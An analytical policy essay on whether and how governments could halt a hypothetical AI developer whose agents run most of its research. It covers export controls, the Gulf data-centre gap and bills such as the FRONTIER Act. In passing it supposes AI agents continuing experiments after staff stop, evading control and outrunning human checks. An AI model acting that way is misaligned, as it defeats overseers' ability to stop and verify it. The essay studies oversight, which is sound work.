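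On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would work with other departments to examine Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March the authorities stopped two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the commission's one-line statement did not name Meta.

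The order gave no reasons. The law firm O'Melveny infers that it was issued under China's measures for security reviews of foreign investment, which took effect in 2021, because the office that issued it conducts those reviews. The order referred to the Manus "project" and not to a particular company, which O'Melveny reads as a sign that officials were disregarding the Singapore registration and looking at the Chinese business behind it. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks the order was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under these measures.

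Observers disagree about the motive. An unnamed person told the Financial Times that the order was mainly meant to warn against similar deals and to gain leverage before a summit between Xi and President Trump, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The same person thought a completed deal would be hard to reverse. Meta nevertheless cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by mid-June, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On 11 August, Manus said it was becoming independent again and would delete data that some users had generated since the purchase.

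The authorities issued the order 109 days after announcing their inquiry, and Manus announced its independence 106 days after the order. The travel ban came sooner and may have mattered as much as the order, since it kept the founders from following their company abroad. Meta had already built Manus into some of its products, and even a full separation would not remove what Meta's engineers had learned from it.

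Officials could not use the power to review foreign purchases against the hypothetical Chinese company, because there is no such purchase to review. To stop its research, they would have to use the emergency statutes or informal pressure.

### The gene-editing scandal of 2018

The clearest Chinese precedent for stopping research comes from biology. On 26 November 2018 news broke that He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, had edited the genes of human embryos and twin girls had been born. The National Health Commission ordered an investigation the same day. By 29 November the science ministry had told the institutions involved to suspend the work of everyone who had taken part.

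Provincial investigators reported in January 2019 that He Jiankui had organised the project secretly since 2016, evaded supervision and used a forged ethics approval. The university dismissed him. That December, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China's 2003 guidelines had banned such experiments but carried no criminal penalties. The legislature created a specific offence only afterwards, which took effect in March 2021.

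Officials therefore halted the project within days of learning about it, without waiting for a law that covered it. But they had missed it for more than two years, and the children had already been born. A warning about AI would solve part of that problem, because officials would know where to look. But stopping a frontier developer would be harder than suspending a few scientists, because its AI agents could keep running experiments after the staff stopped work.

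### How quickly China could stop a laboratory

Some people argue that China could halt a laboratory faster than any other state. The gene-editing case supports this view, as does China's ban on Nexperia exports four days after the Dutch order. Chinese officials have also shut down large computing sites. In June 2021 Sichuan province gave power companies about two days to cut off 26 suspected bitcoin mining projects, whose rows of specialised computers resemble an AI data centre. A developer could not expect a Chinese judge to suspend a similar order overnight, as an American judge might.

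The bitcoin ban also gives some reason to doubt that China could fully enforce a halt. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to zero in July 2021 but was back above 20 percent by September. Some miners had probably kept operating and hidden their location. Frontier training would be easier to police, because a site with tens of thousands of accelerators is harder to hide than a small mine, though smaller experiments might continue on rented machines elsewhere.

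Local officials could be slow to act against a company that brings investment and prestige. Their reluctance could delay the response in its most important days, because the emergency plan normally puts provincial governments in charge of the first response to the most serious incidents. Wuhan's mayor admitted in January 2020 that his city had not released information about the coronavirus promptly, and said he had needed permission from higher authorities. NPC Observer's *June 2024* (2024) explains that the revised Emergency Response Law came from a programme to fix weaknesses the pandemic had exposed. The law now punishes officials who delay or conceal reports, and the plan forbids them from suppressing urgent information. These rules would matter less if national leaders were already directing the response.

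Rivalry with the United States could keep China's leaders from ordering a halt. If they believed that American developers were continuing, they might prefer to supervise the research more closely or take it over. They might also be reluctant to halt it because they have made AI central to their plans for economic growth. For similar reasons, a Chinese company might withhold evidence that its AI research was being automated, especially if it thought it would lose its lead by reporting honestly.

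The claim that China could act fastest is convincing if its top leaders have already decided to stop a known laboratory in China, but much less so if they must first discover the problem and agree on a response. No publicly known order has yet stopped a Chinese developer from training a model, so both sides of the debate rely on evidence from other industries.

### Review and compensation

A company that receives a written order can apply for administrative reconsideration, usually by a higher authority, or sue in an administrative court. Filing a case does not normally suspend the order, and a court can take six months to reach a first judgment. Courts cannot hear challenges to acts of state in defence or foreign affairs, so they probably could not review a decision to mobilise. The Data Security Law and the Foreign Investment Law make security review decisions final, so Meta had little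 prospect of overturning the Manus order in a Chinese court.

A company could argue that an emergency order was disproportionate, because Article 10 of the Emergency Response Law requires officials to choose the measures that best protect people's rights when several are available. If the emergency prevented a case from going ahead, Article 13 would suspend the proceedings and the relevant time limits. Like the Civil Code, the law requires compensation for requisitioned property, but it does not expressly provide compensation for experiments a company could not run during a halt.

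An unpublished instruction would be even harder to challenge, because the company might have no document to show a court. The National Security Law gives companies a right to complain about unlawful acts by officials, but a developer that needed the same officials to approve its next chatbot would have a strong reason not to complain.

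## Computers in foreign countries

If a halt order stopped the hypothetical developer's research agents in the United States, they could keep running on its 50,000 accelerators in the Gulf. American law applies to that site in several ways, but enforcing it there depends largely on the host government.

### Making rules and enforcing them

Under international law, a state can make rules for conduct abroad if it has an accepted connection to that conduct, but it cannot send police or inspectors into another country without that country's consent. It can still use its powers at home to punish people who disobey abroad. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the US Supreme Court upheld fines of $60,000 on an American oil executive in France who had ignored subpoenas to return and testify. The government could collect the money from his property in the United States.

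Three possible connections matter for the Gulf site:

- Territory. The host state has full authority over the building and everyone in it.

- Nationality. The United States can regulate the developer as an American company, and its American staff wherever they work. If the developer owns the site through a company incorporated in the Gulf, that subsidiary ordinarily has local nationality.

- The item. The United States claims continuing authority over chips made with American technology, wherever they go. Other governments have often rejected this claim.

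American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on job discrimination did not protect an American working in Saudi Arabia for an American oil company, and Congress then amended the law to cover such workers. A Defense Production Act directive to idle AI accelerators in the Gulf could fail for the same reason.

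Commerce could reduce this problem by addressing the order to the parent company and forbidding its American staff to send code, money or instructions to the Gulf site. That would regulate conduct inside the United States. Congress and the president can also hold a parent company liable for what its subsidiaries do. Since 2012, for example, American companies have faced penalties if foreign firms they own or control do business with Iran.

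### Control through the chip

The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to some goods made abroad. If a manufacturer uses certain American technology, software or equipment, the product is subject to American rules even if it never enters the United States. Most advanced AI chips are covered, because factories in Taiwan make them with American tools, often to American designs. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the version of the rule for advanced chips applies to every destination, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS) kept that scope when it revised its chip controls in November 2026.

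The developer might therefore need a licence to re-export its accelerators to a third country, or to hand them to another company in the same Gulf state. The regulations also define a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as an "in-country transfer", so Commerce may be able to control what the machines are used for as well as where they are.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the owner or operator of a foreign data centre already needs a licence if the site starts providing large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. This applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips.

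The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure that adds up the performance of all the chips involved. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach it. A Gulf site with 50,000 H100s would need a licence if it rented a little over 1.5 percent of them to a Chinese company.

The November rule does not restrict the developer's use of its Gulf accelerators, because the developer uses them for its own research. But Commerce could write a similar rule restricting the use of advanced chips abroad for experiments run by AI agents. Commerce would then have more direct control over the Gulf accelerators than over the 200,000 in the United States, because the American ones have not been exported. The developer could argue that the end use has not changed, because it bought the accelerators for AI research and still uses them for that.

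The same rule weakened American control over model weights. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control-list entry for weights and a related foreign direct product rule, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. If the developer had no copy in the Gulf, officials could not use that entry to stop it from sending one there. They would need to issue an is-informed letter or a new control along with the halt order, because a two-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection.

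### The difficulty with rented computing power

A customer who rents time on a distant chip receives the results of a computation, but the chip does not move. Under BIS's old guidance on cloud services, renting out computing capacity fell outside its export rules.

A US rule of October 2023 restricted sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not expressly mention rented capacity, so Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could rent them. Data centres serving Chinese customers then grew in Southeast Asia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that the 2023 wording already covered some of these arrangements, including those in which a Chinese company was the main remote user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks BIS for presenting a new interpretation as if it had applied for years.

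The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has some basis for regulating a change in how chips abroad are used, but its authority over renting out access to them is less certain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A developer challenging a similar rule on automated research would cite that support to argue that BIS lacks the authority under existing law.

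The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

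The bill would help little in the hypothetical case. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the bill covers a "foreign person" who uses a controlled item over a network from another location. An American researcher in California directing the Gulf accelerators is not a foreign person, so the bill would leave the same gap as an export control letter.

Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export. Legis1 reports that the Commerce Department would have 180 days to introduce the requirement, and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0. In mid-November Congress was still negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman who opposes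 it.

Location checks could show that someone had moved accelerators out of the Gulf site, but not what experiments the accelerators were running. Chips exported before the requirement took effect might not support the checks.

### Conditions on chip sales to the Gulf

When a chip export needs a licence, the US Commerce Department can attach conditions to the licence. In November 2025 it authorised two state-linked companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. A future licence could also require a data centre's operator to admit inspectors, record what its AI agents do, and stop specified experiments when the department asks.

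Such a condition would be most useful if Commerce wrote it before the warning. Commerce can suspend or revoke a licence without notice, which would stop further deliveries but not bring back chips that had already arrived. The buyer might accept a new condition to keep later shipments coming, but it would have less reason to if it already had all the chips it wanted.

A US rule of July 2026 made some of these sales easier by exempting UAE government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, from the licence requirement for advanced chips in the UAE. The list of companies in Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* does not include Anthropic. The exemption for G42 and its cloud company Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*.

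If the hypothetical site were in the UAE and the developer were on the list of exempt companies, Commerce could not attach conditions to new shipments through individual licences. It could still remove the developer from the list or use its controls on particular end uses, which apply to exempt companies too. A developer outside the list would need permission to get more accelerators, so Commerce could bargain over how the developer used the ones it already had.

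### Cloud providers as enforcers

If the developer rented machines in the Gulf from an American cloud provider, officials could also act through that provider. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that providers can keep records of customers, verify what those customers do and cut off any who break the rules. Providers can probably distinguish a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model, and measure how much computing power the run uses. But they generally can't verify finer details without seeing the customer's code and data. A provider might therefore notice a large training run in the Gulf without knowing whether people or AI agents had designed it.

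A provider can cut off a customer within minutes, though courts abroad may intervene. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

### When the host government resists

Besides refusing to help, the host state could order the site to keep running, put it under a local administrator, or seize it under its own law. Two disputes between the United States and its European allies show how this can happen.

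In 1965 the US Treasury told Fruehauf, a trailer manufacturer in Detroit, to stop its French subsidiary from supplying 60 trailers for export to China. Fruehauf, which owned about two-thirds of the subsidiary, told it to cancel the contract. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, arguing that cancellation could ruin the company and cost more than 600 jobs. A French court appointed an administrator for three months to carry out the contract, and an appeals court in Paris upheld the decision. The Treasury then dropped the matter because Fruehauf no longer controlled the subsidiary.

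The second dispute was over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 President Reagan extended American sanctions on the project to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign manufacturers using American technology under licence. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, which is still the main objection to controlling an item after export.

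France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver compressors for the pipeline. The compressors left Le Havre in August, and the United States barred the subsidiary from receiving American goods and technology. Britain forbade several companies to comply with the sanctions, and a Dutch court ordered another American-owned subsidiary to fulfil its contract. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November. In both disputes the host country could control the local company, while the United States could punish it only by cutting the company's ties with America.

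Some governments have since made it illegal to obey certain foreign laws. The EU's blocking statute, adopted in 1996, forbids EU companies and residents from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Companies can seek compensation for losses those laws cause, and can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if not complying would cause serious harm. The statute would not protect a European contractor at the Gulf site from American export controls unless the Commission added those controls to the annex.

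China's rules of January 2021 don't list the foreign measures they cover. The commerce ministry can forbid compliance with a foreign measure that it considers an unjustified restriction on Chinese companies' dealings with third countries. If an American order caused a Chinese company to lose computers it rented in the Gulf, the ministry could forbid compliance with the order. The company could then sue in a Chinese court those who had obeyed it, which would worry a supplier with a large business in China.

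A Gulf government deciding whether to resist would have to consider its need for American chips and military protection. Washington might threaten measures like those in the November rule, which lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion of the controls on Chinese access. Such threats could persuade a host government to close the hypothetical site, but a direct request might work faster, especially if American officials shared the evidence behind the warning.

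### Who can actually stop the machines

The developer's administrators could probably stop the Gulf accelerators before officials from any government reached the building. If staff in the United States had remote access, an American order could require them to end the experiments, cancel the agents' passwords and save the records. In an early version of this, during the Dresser dispute, the parent company cut off its French subsidiary's access to technical data on the parent's computers in Pittsburgh.

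Remote access might last only until the host state objected. Local staff could disconnect the site from the parent company's network and keep the agents running there. U.S. officials might want the weights deleted before that happened, but deletion could destroy evidence and might miss a backup copy.

Withholding software updates and spare parts would take effect slowly. Existing software would keep running, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. Meta reported 148 interruptions from faulty processors and 72 from faulty memory during a 54-day training run on 16,384 accelerators. Even if each of these faults had permanently disabled an accelerator, the annual loss would have been about 9 percent. At that rate, the Gulf site would still have more than 45,000 working accelerators after a year without replacements.

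Recalling staff could have a larger effect in the first weeks. The United States could forbid Americans to service the site and prosecute violators on their return. It would have far less power over local technicians or engineers from other countries, whom the host country could offer to employ. The AI agents might also take over some software maintenance.

### Moving the research abroad

A thirty-day halt would leave little time to build or equip another large data centre. The immediate danger is that the developer would move its most important experiments to the 50,000 accelerators it already has in the Gulf and postpone everything else. If those experiments had used fewer than a fifth of its machines before the halt, they might hardly slow down. The developer could also rent more capacity abroad, but only if other companies had enough machines available.

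A halt lasting years would create a stronger incentive to move AI work abroad. Heim and colleagues warn that it could migrate to countries with weaker oversight unless governments adopt similar rules. After Congress tightened controls on satellites in 1998, according to the Townhall article, foreign manufacturers began to sell satellites without American parts. China's production of its own chips could make a similar change possible in AI. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to the article, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

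Moving an established American developer abroad would be harder than changing suppliers. The developer would need electricity, buildings and staff there, and export licences to send its accelerators to many countries, including most Gulf states unless an exemption applied. Shipping them to many US allies would not ordinarily require a licence, so the Commerce Department would need a new control to stop it. The developer's researchers could move more easily. Export controls could restrict the code they took with them, but they would still remember what they had learned from their experiments.

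## Whether new standby laws are needed, and what they would contain

Congress has never passed a law for halting dangerous AI research. It could pass a standby statute in advance, with powers that take effect only when a stated condition is met. Whether one is needed depends partly on what the government can already compel, and the arrangements the Trump administration made for frontier AI in 2026 compel very little.

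### Voluntary arrangements

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. A developer whose model reaches the threshold can give federal evaluators access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order neither requires developers to wait nor lets officials block a release. Because the test measures hacking ability, a model that is excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking might never reach the threshold.

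The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Six companies promised internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Because the controls apply during training, they should cover unreleased models. But a company that ignored the Accord would not be breaking any law, and the text suggests only that legislation may make sense "over time". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

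On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its report is due after 120 days, around the start of February 2027. According to the Hindustan Times, the group's reported charter directs it to consider whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a duty would not obviously require a company to disclose that AI agents had taken over most of its research.

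Clayton said on 17 October that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). The Force has since called incident reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of sanctions or of how officials would check compliance. Without a statute, the Force can investigate, recommend and apply pressure, but it cannot order the hypothetical developer to stop an experiment.

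### Bills that would authorise a halt

The FRONTIER Act would create the express power that existing law lacks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Under section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has four stages:

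1. Provisional order. The secretary could act on a preliminary determination, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too imminent for that, the notice could come afterwards. The order would last up to 45 days.

2. Hearing. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary would have to share all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it.

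3. Final order. After making a full written finding, the secretary could issue an order lasting 90 days. Each renewal would require a new finding, but the bill sets no limit on the number of renewals.

4. Release. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it. The secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met them or the risk had passed.

Several other proposals would allow a halt on different terms:

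| Proposal | Who could order a halt | What must happen first | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Covered |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | A serious incident outside structured testing | Not covered |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Covers a model's use as well as its release |
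| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the Act itself | Nothing; the pause lasts until a federal safety agency exists | Covered |

The Kill Switch Act applies only to systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026), so it would not cover the hypothetical developer's research model. Anthropic's draft bill would prevent any other federal department or official from suspending a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic would itself be subject to the law it is proposing.

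Stan (2026) reported that Senate negotiators have discussed a power to block unsafe models (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Reuters (2026) reported that they have also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

These proposals may have to wait for the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

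### The argument over legislating

The administration has mostly relied on voluntary pledges and the powers it already has. The New Republic opinion article mentioned earlier also relies heavily on existing law, particularly the Defense Production Act. Supporters of this approach can point to the June export control letter, which took two models offline within hours. They can also argue that, under Justice Jackson's framework, a new statute would put a president who departed from its procedure in a weaker legal position.

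But a similar letter would not stop American researchers working on an unreleased model. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, found existing powers inadequate for a full licensing regime. The institute also thinks presidents should rarely create such a regime without Congress.

Anthropic's call in June for a statutory power to block unsafe releases is more relevant to a temporary halt. In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen went further, asking for binding standards and more examination of models before companies use them internally.

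Opponents of new emergency powers fear that officials would keep using them after the danger had passed, or use them against companies they disliked. The Cato Institute has warned against making emergency rule normal. Recent electricity orders support this concern. The Energy Department issued 21 emergency orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act between 1977 and 2024, then 61 in two years, according to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. The department repeatedly renewed some of them to keep old power plants open. The D.C. Circuit rejected the department's broad reading of "emergency" and struck down an order covering the Campbell coal plant.

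The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 suggests that favouritism is also a danger. A secretary who could halt one laboratory's research would have a more powerful way to reward its competitors. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) complains that the June review process appeared to operate without published criteria. She suggests publishing the thresholds that trigger a review but keeping the tests classified, as export control officials have done with encryption.

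Officials used old, broadly worded laws in every case, so these examples are stronger evidence against vague powers than against a carefully limited statute. The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This could prevent some improvised orders, but officials could still issue others by citing a different reason, such as keeping a model from foreign intelligence services, the legal ground that Commerce used in June. And if section 8 turned out to be too narrow in a real crisis, the president could not use a Defense Production Act directive against the same danger.

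### Lessons from older emergency laws

**Nuclear facilities.** When Congress declares a war or national emergency, section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspend licences, enter a plant, take back nuclear material or order a plant to operate, if it finds this necessary for the common defence and security. The government must pay just compensation for damage caused by taking the material or operating the plant.

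An AI law could copy the nuclear law's clear list of physical powers and its promise of payment. The nuclear law's trigger would be a poor one to copy, because a presidential declaration is not enough and Congress has not declared war since 1942. Officials also know in advance where nuclear facilities and material are because of a licensing system, and no such system exists for model weights.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue emergency safety orders without notice. In March 2019 it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the model's second fatal crash, and the order stayed in force for about 20 months. China and the European Union had grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, which suggests that a regulator may hesitate to use its legal powers when a major national company is involved.

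Aviation law also has a useful model for quick review. If the FAA immediately suspends an operator's certificate, the operator has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board whether a real emergency exists. The board must answer within five days and can take up to 60 days to decide the appeal itself.

The US health secretary can immediately suspend approval of a drug that presents an "imminent hazard" to public health. Secretary Joseph Califano used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug linked to fatal side effects. Under federal regulations, officials can find an imminent hazard at any point in a chain of events that may lead to harm, without waiting until the harm is about to occur.

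The Food and Drug Administration's "clinical hold" is closer to what a government would want after an AI warning, because it stops private research on a product that nobody can yet buy. Officials can impose a hold by telephone if a drug trial exposes people to unreasonable risk. If the company asks in writing to resume, the agency must reply with reasons within 30 days. Clinical holds work partly because a company must send its plans to the agency before testing a new drug on people. AI developers have no comparable duty before they let AI agents run experiments.

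Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 lets the cabinet declare a national emergency only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that one exists and that no other Canadian law can deal with it effectively. To declare a public order emergency, the cabinet must also identify a threat to Canada's security, as defined in the country's intelligence law. A public order declaration expires after 30 days unless the government extends it, and Parliament can revoke it earlier. The government must compensate people for losses, and a public inquiry must follow.

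Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency under Canada's Emergencies Act on 14 February 2022 to end blockades by truck drivers and other opponents of pandemic restrictions. It banned some gatherings and had banks freeze protesters' accounts without court orders. It revoked the declaration nine days later. The judge who led the inquiry concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the Act's conditions. The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024, finding that the declaration was unreasonable and that some of the measures violated constitutional rights. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that decision in January 2026.

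The detailed conditions in Canada's Emergencies Act gave courts specific limits to enforce, but the first ruling came almost two years after the emergency ended. A developer under a thirty-day halt would need a decision within days. The Act's requirement that no other law be adequate could also cause trouble in an AI statute, because a developer would argue that officials could have used the Defense Production Act instead.

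### Drafting a standby statute

The trigger is the hardest clause of a standby law to write. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition does not mention AI research automation, so the secretary would have to argue that agents designing their own successors created a material risk of one of these events.

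The bill's wording somewhat supports that argument because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" risk. The secretary could argue that the risk was already present even if any disaster was months away, much as health officials can act early in a chain of events. A developer would reply that this reading leaves "imminent" with little meaning.

Congress could instead measure automation directly, for example by the share of research tasks that agents lead. Companies currently measure this share themselves, and a fixed threshold might count harmless work or miss the most important experiments. It would be safer if exceeding the threshold only required the developer to admit inspectors and disclose where it kept its model weights. Officials could order a halt only if they also found that the developer could not reliably monitor or control the agents, or that the next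 model was likely to be dangerous.

A separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would provide part of this alarm. It would give developers seven days to report evidence that a model can autonomously speed up the development of more powerful AI systems. For the most serious reports, Commerce would then have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

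The permitted orders should be narrower than a complete shutdown. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could restrict particular uses or people, or allow work to continue only with specified safeguards. An order would normally cover any later model trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, which would make it harder to continue the same project under a new name. But section 8 of the act does not let officials enter a building, preserve records or secure model weights. They would need other powers, such as those in section 705 of the Defense Production Act, to check that the developer had obeyed.

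The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, proposed much more in a 2024 model bill. It would have created a licensing agency for advanced AI, with emergency powers to stop work and take control of hardware. The agency's head could have acted alone for a limited period before needing the president's support. A power to seize hardware would help with a developer that refused to obey, but it would also make misuse of emergency powers more damaging. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, have listed what a halt would require in practice, including the ability to track chips and monitor what they run. Governments would need to build much of this before a warning, because inspectors could not locate a developer's machines with legal authority alone.

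A standby law needs to coordinate how long an order lasts with when courts can review it. The FRONTIER Act would bar courts from reviewing a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore have to wait 45 days to argue in court that the secretary had misread the statute. The five-day review in aviation would be fairer, and Anthropic's proposal to require a judge's order from the start would be fairer still. But a judge might need days to understand the evidence while the agents continued working. Congress could let the secretary act alone for a few days and then require a judge's approval. It could also require its own approval for any halt that lasted more than, say, 120 days, to avoid the repeated renewals seen with the electricity orders.

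Section 8 contains no compensation clause, so a company would have to seek compensation under the Constitution and would probably get nothing for a short halt. Congress could promise to pay for idle machines, perhaps at less than their rental price, unless the developer had hidden evidence or caused the danger through its own violations. This would make cooperation cheaper for the developer and make officials think harder before extending an order.

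The bill requires the secretary to publish final orders, with sensitive passages removed, and to send every order to congressional committees within three days. Provisional orders could remain unpublished, so the public might not learn of a halt for weeks. A short notice naming the developer and the type of danger would reveal little that could help a thief. The hearing rules, by contrast, require too much disclosure, because the secretary must share the evidence with no exception for classified intelligence. Officials might leave out their best evidence to avoid disclosing it, when they could instead show it privately to a judge or to lawyers with security clearances.

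Violating an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day. The invented developer's American accelerators would rent for about as much, $9.6 million a day at the price assumed earlier, so a company that expected to overtake its rivals might pay the penalty and continue the violation. The threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations would be a much stronger deterrent.

The bill expressly covers internal use, but its audit rules depend partly on revenue. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, only developers with more than $5 billion in gross revenue over three years and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need a permanent outside assessor. Those assessors would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and kept its model for research could avoid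 this supervision, although the secretary could still send it an emergency order. Basing the audit rules on computing power or spending alone would close that gap.

### A thirty-day order in the invented case

Suppose Congress had passed a statute with the stronger safeguards described above, and an inspector then reported that agents were designing most of the developer's experiments and that staff could no longer check their work. The order might run as follows:

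- **Day 1.** The secretary forbids agents to start new experiments on AI training, in the United States or the Gulf. The developer must save its records, list every copy of the weights and stop moving them. Customer services and approved safety research continue.

- **Days 2 to 5.** Inspectors visit the American data centres and compare the machines' activity with the order. The developer's administrators stop the agents in the Gulf remotely. The developer asks a judge to decide whether an emergency exists.

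- **Day 7.** The judge upholds the order for the time being but lets human researchers run small experiments that they have designed themselves.

- **Days 10 to 20.** The developer's engineers answer the evidence in a closed hearing. They show that the agents can work safely on routine software, and the secretary removes that work from the order.

- **Day 30.** The order lapses unless the secretary makes a new finding and the judge approves an extension.

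If the halted experiments had been using 120,000 of the 200,000 American accelerators, leaving those machines idle for thirty days would waste about $173 million of computing time at $2 per accelerator per hour. The developer could reduce the loss by using those machines to serve customers or run permitted research, and any compensation should fall accordingly.

The Gulf site would remain the weakest part of the plan. Congress could apply the order to foreign subsidiaries and punish the American parent if it restarted the agents there, but inspectors could enter the site only with the host government's permission. If that government refused, the secretary would have to decide on day 30 whether to extend a halt that officials could verify on only four-fifths of the developer's machines.
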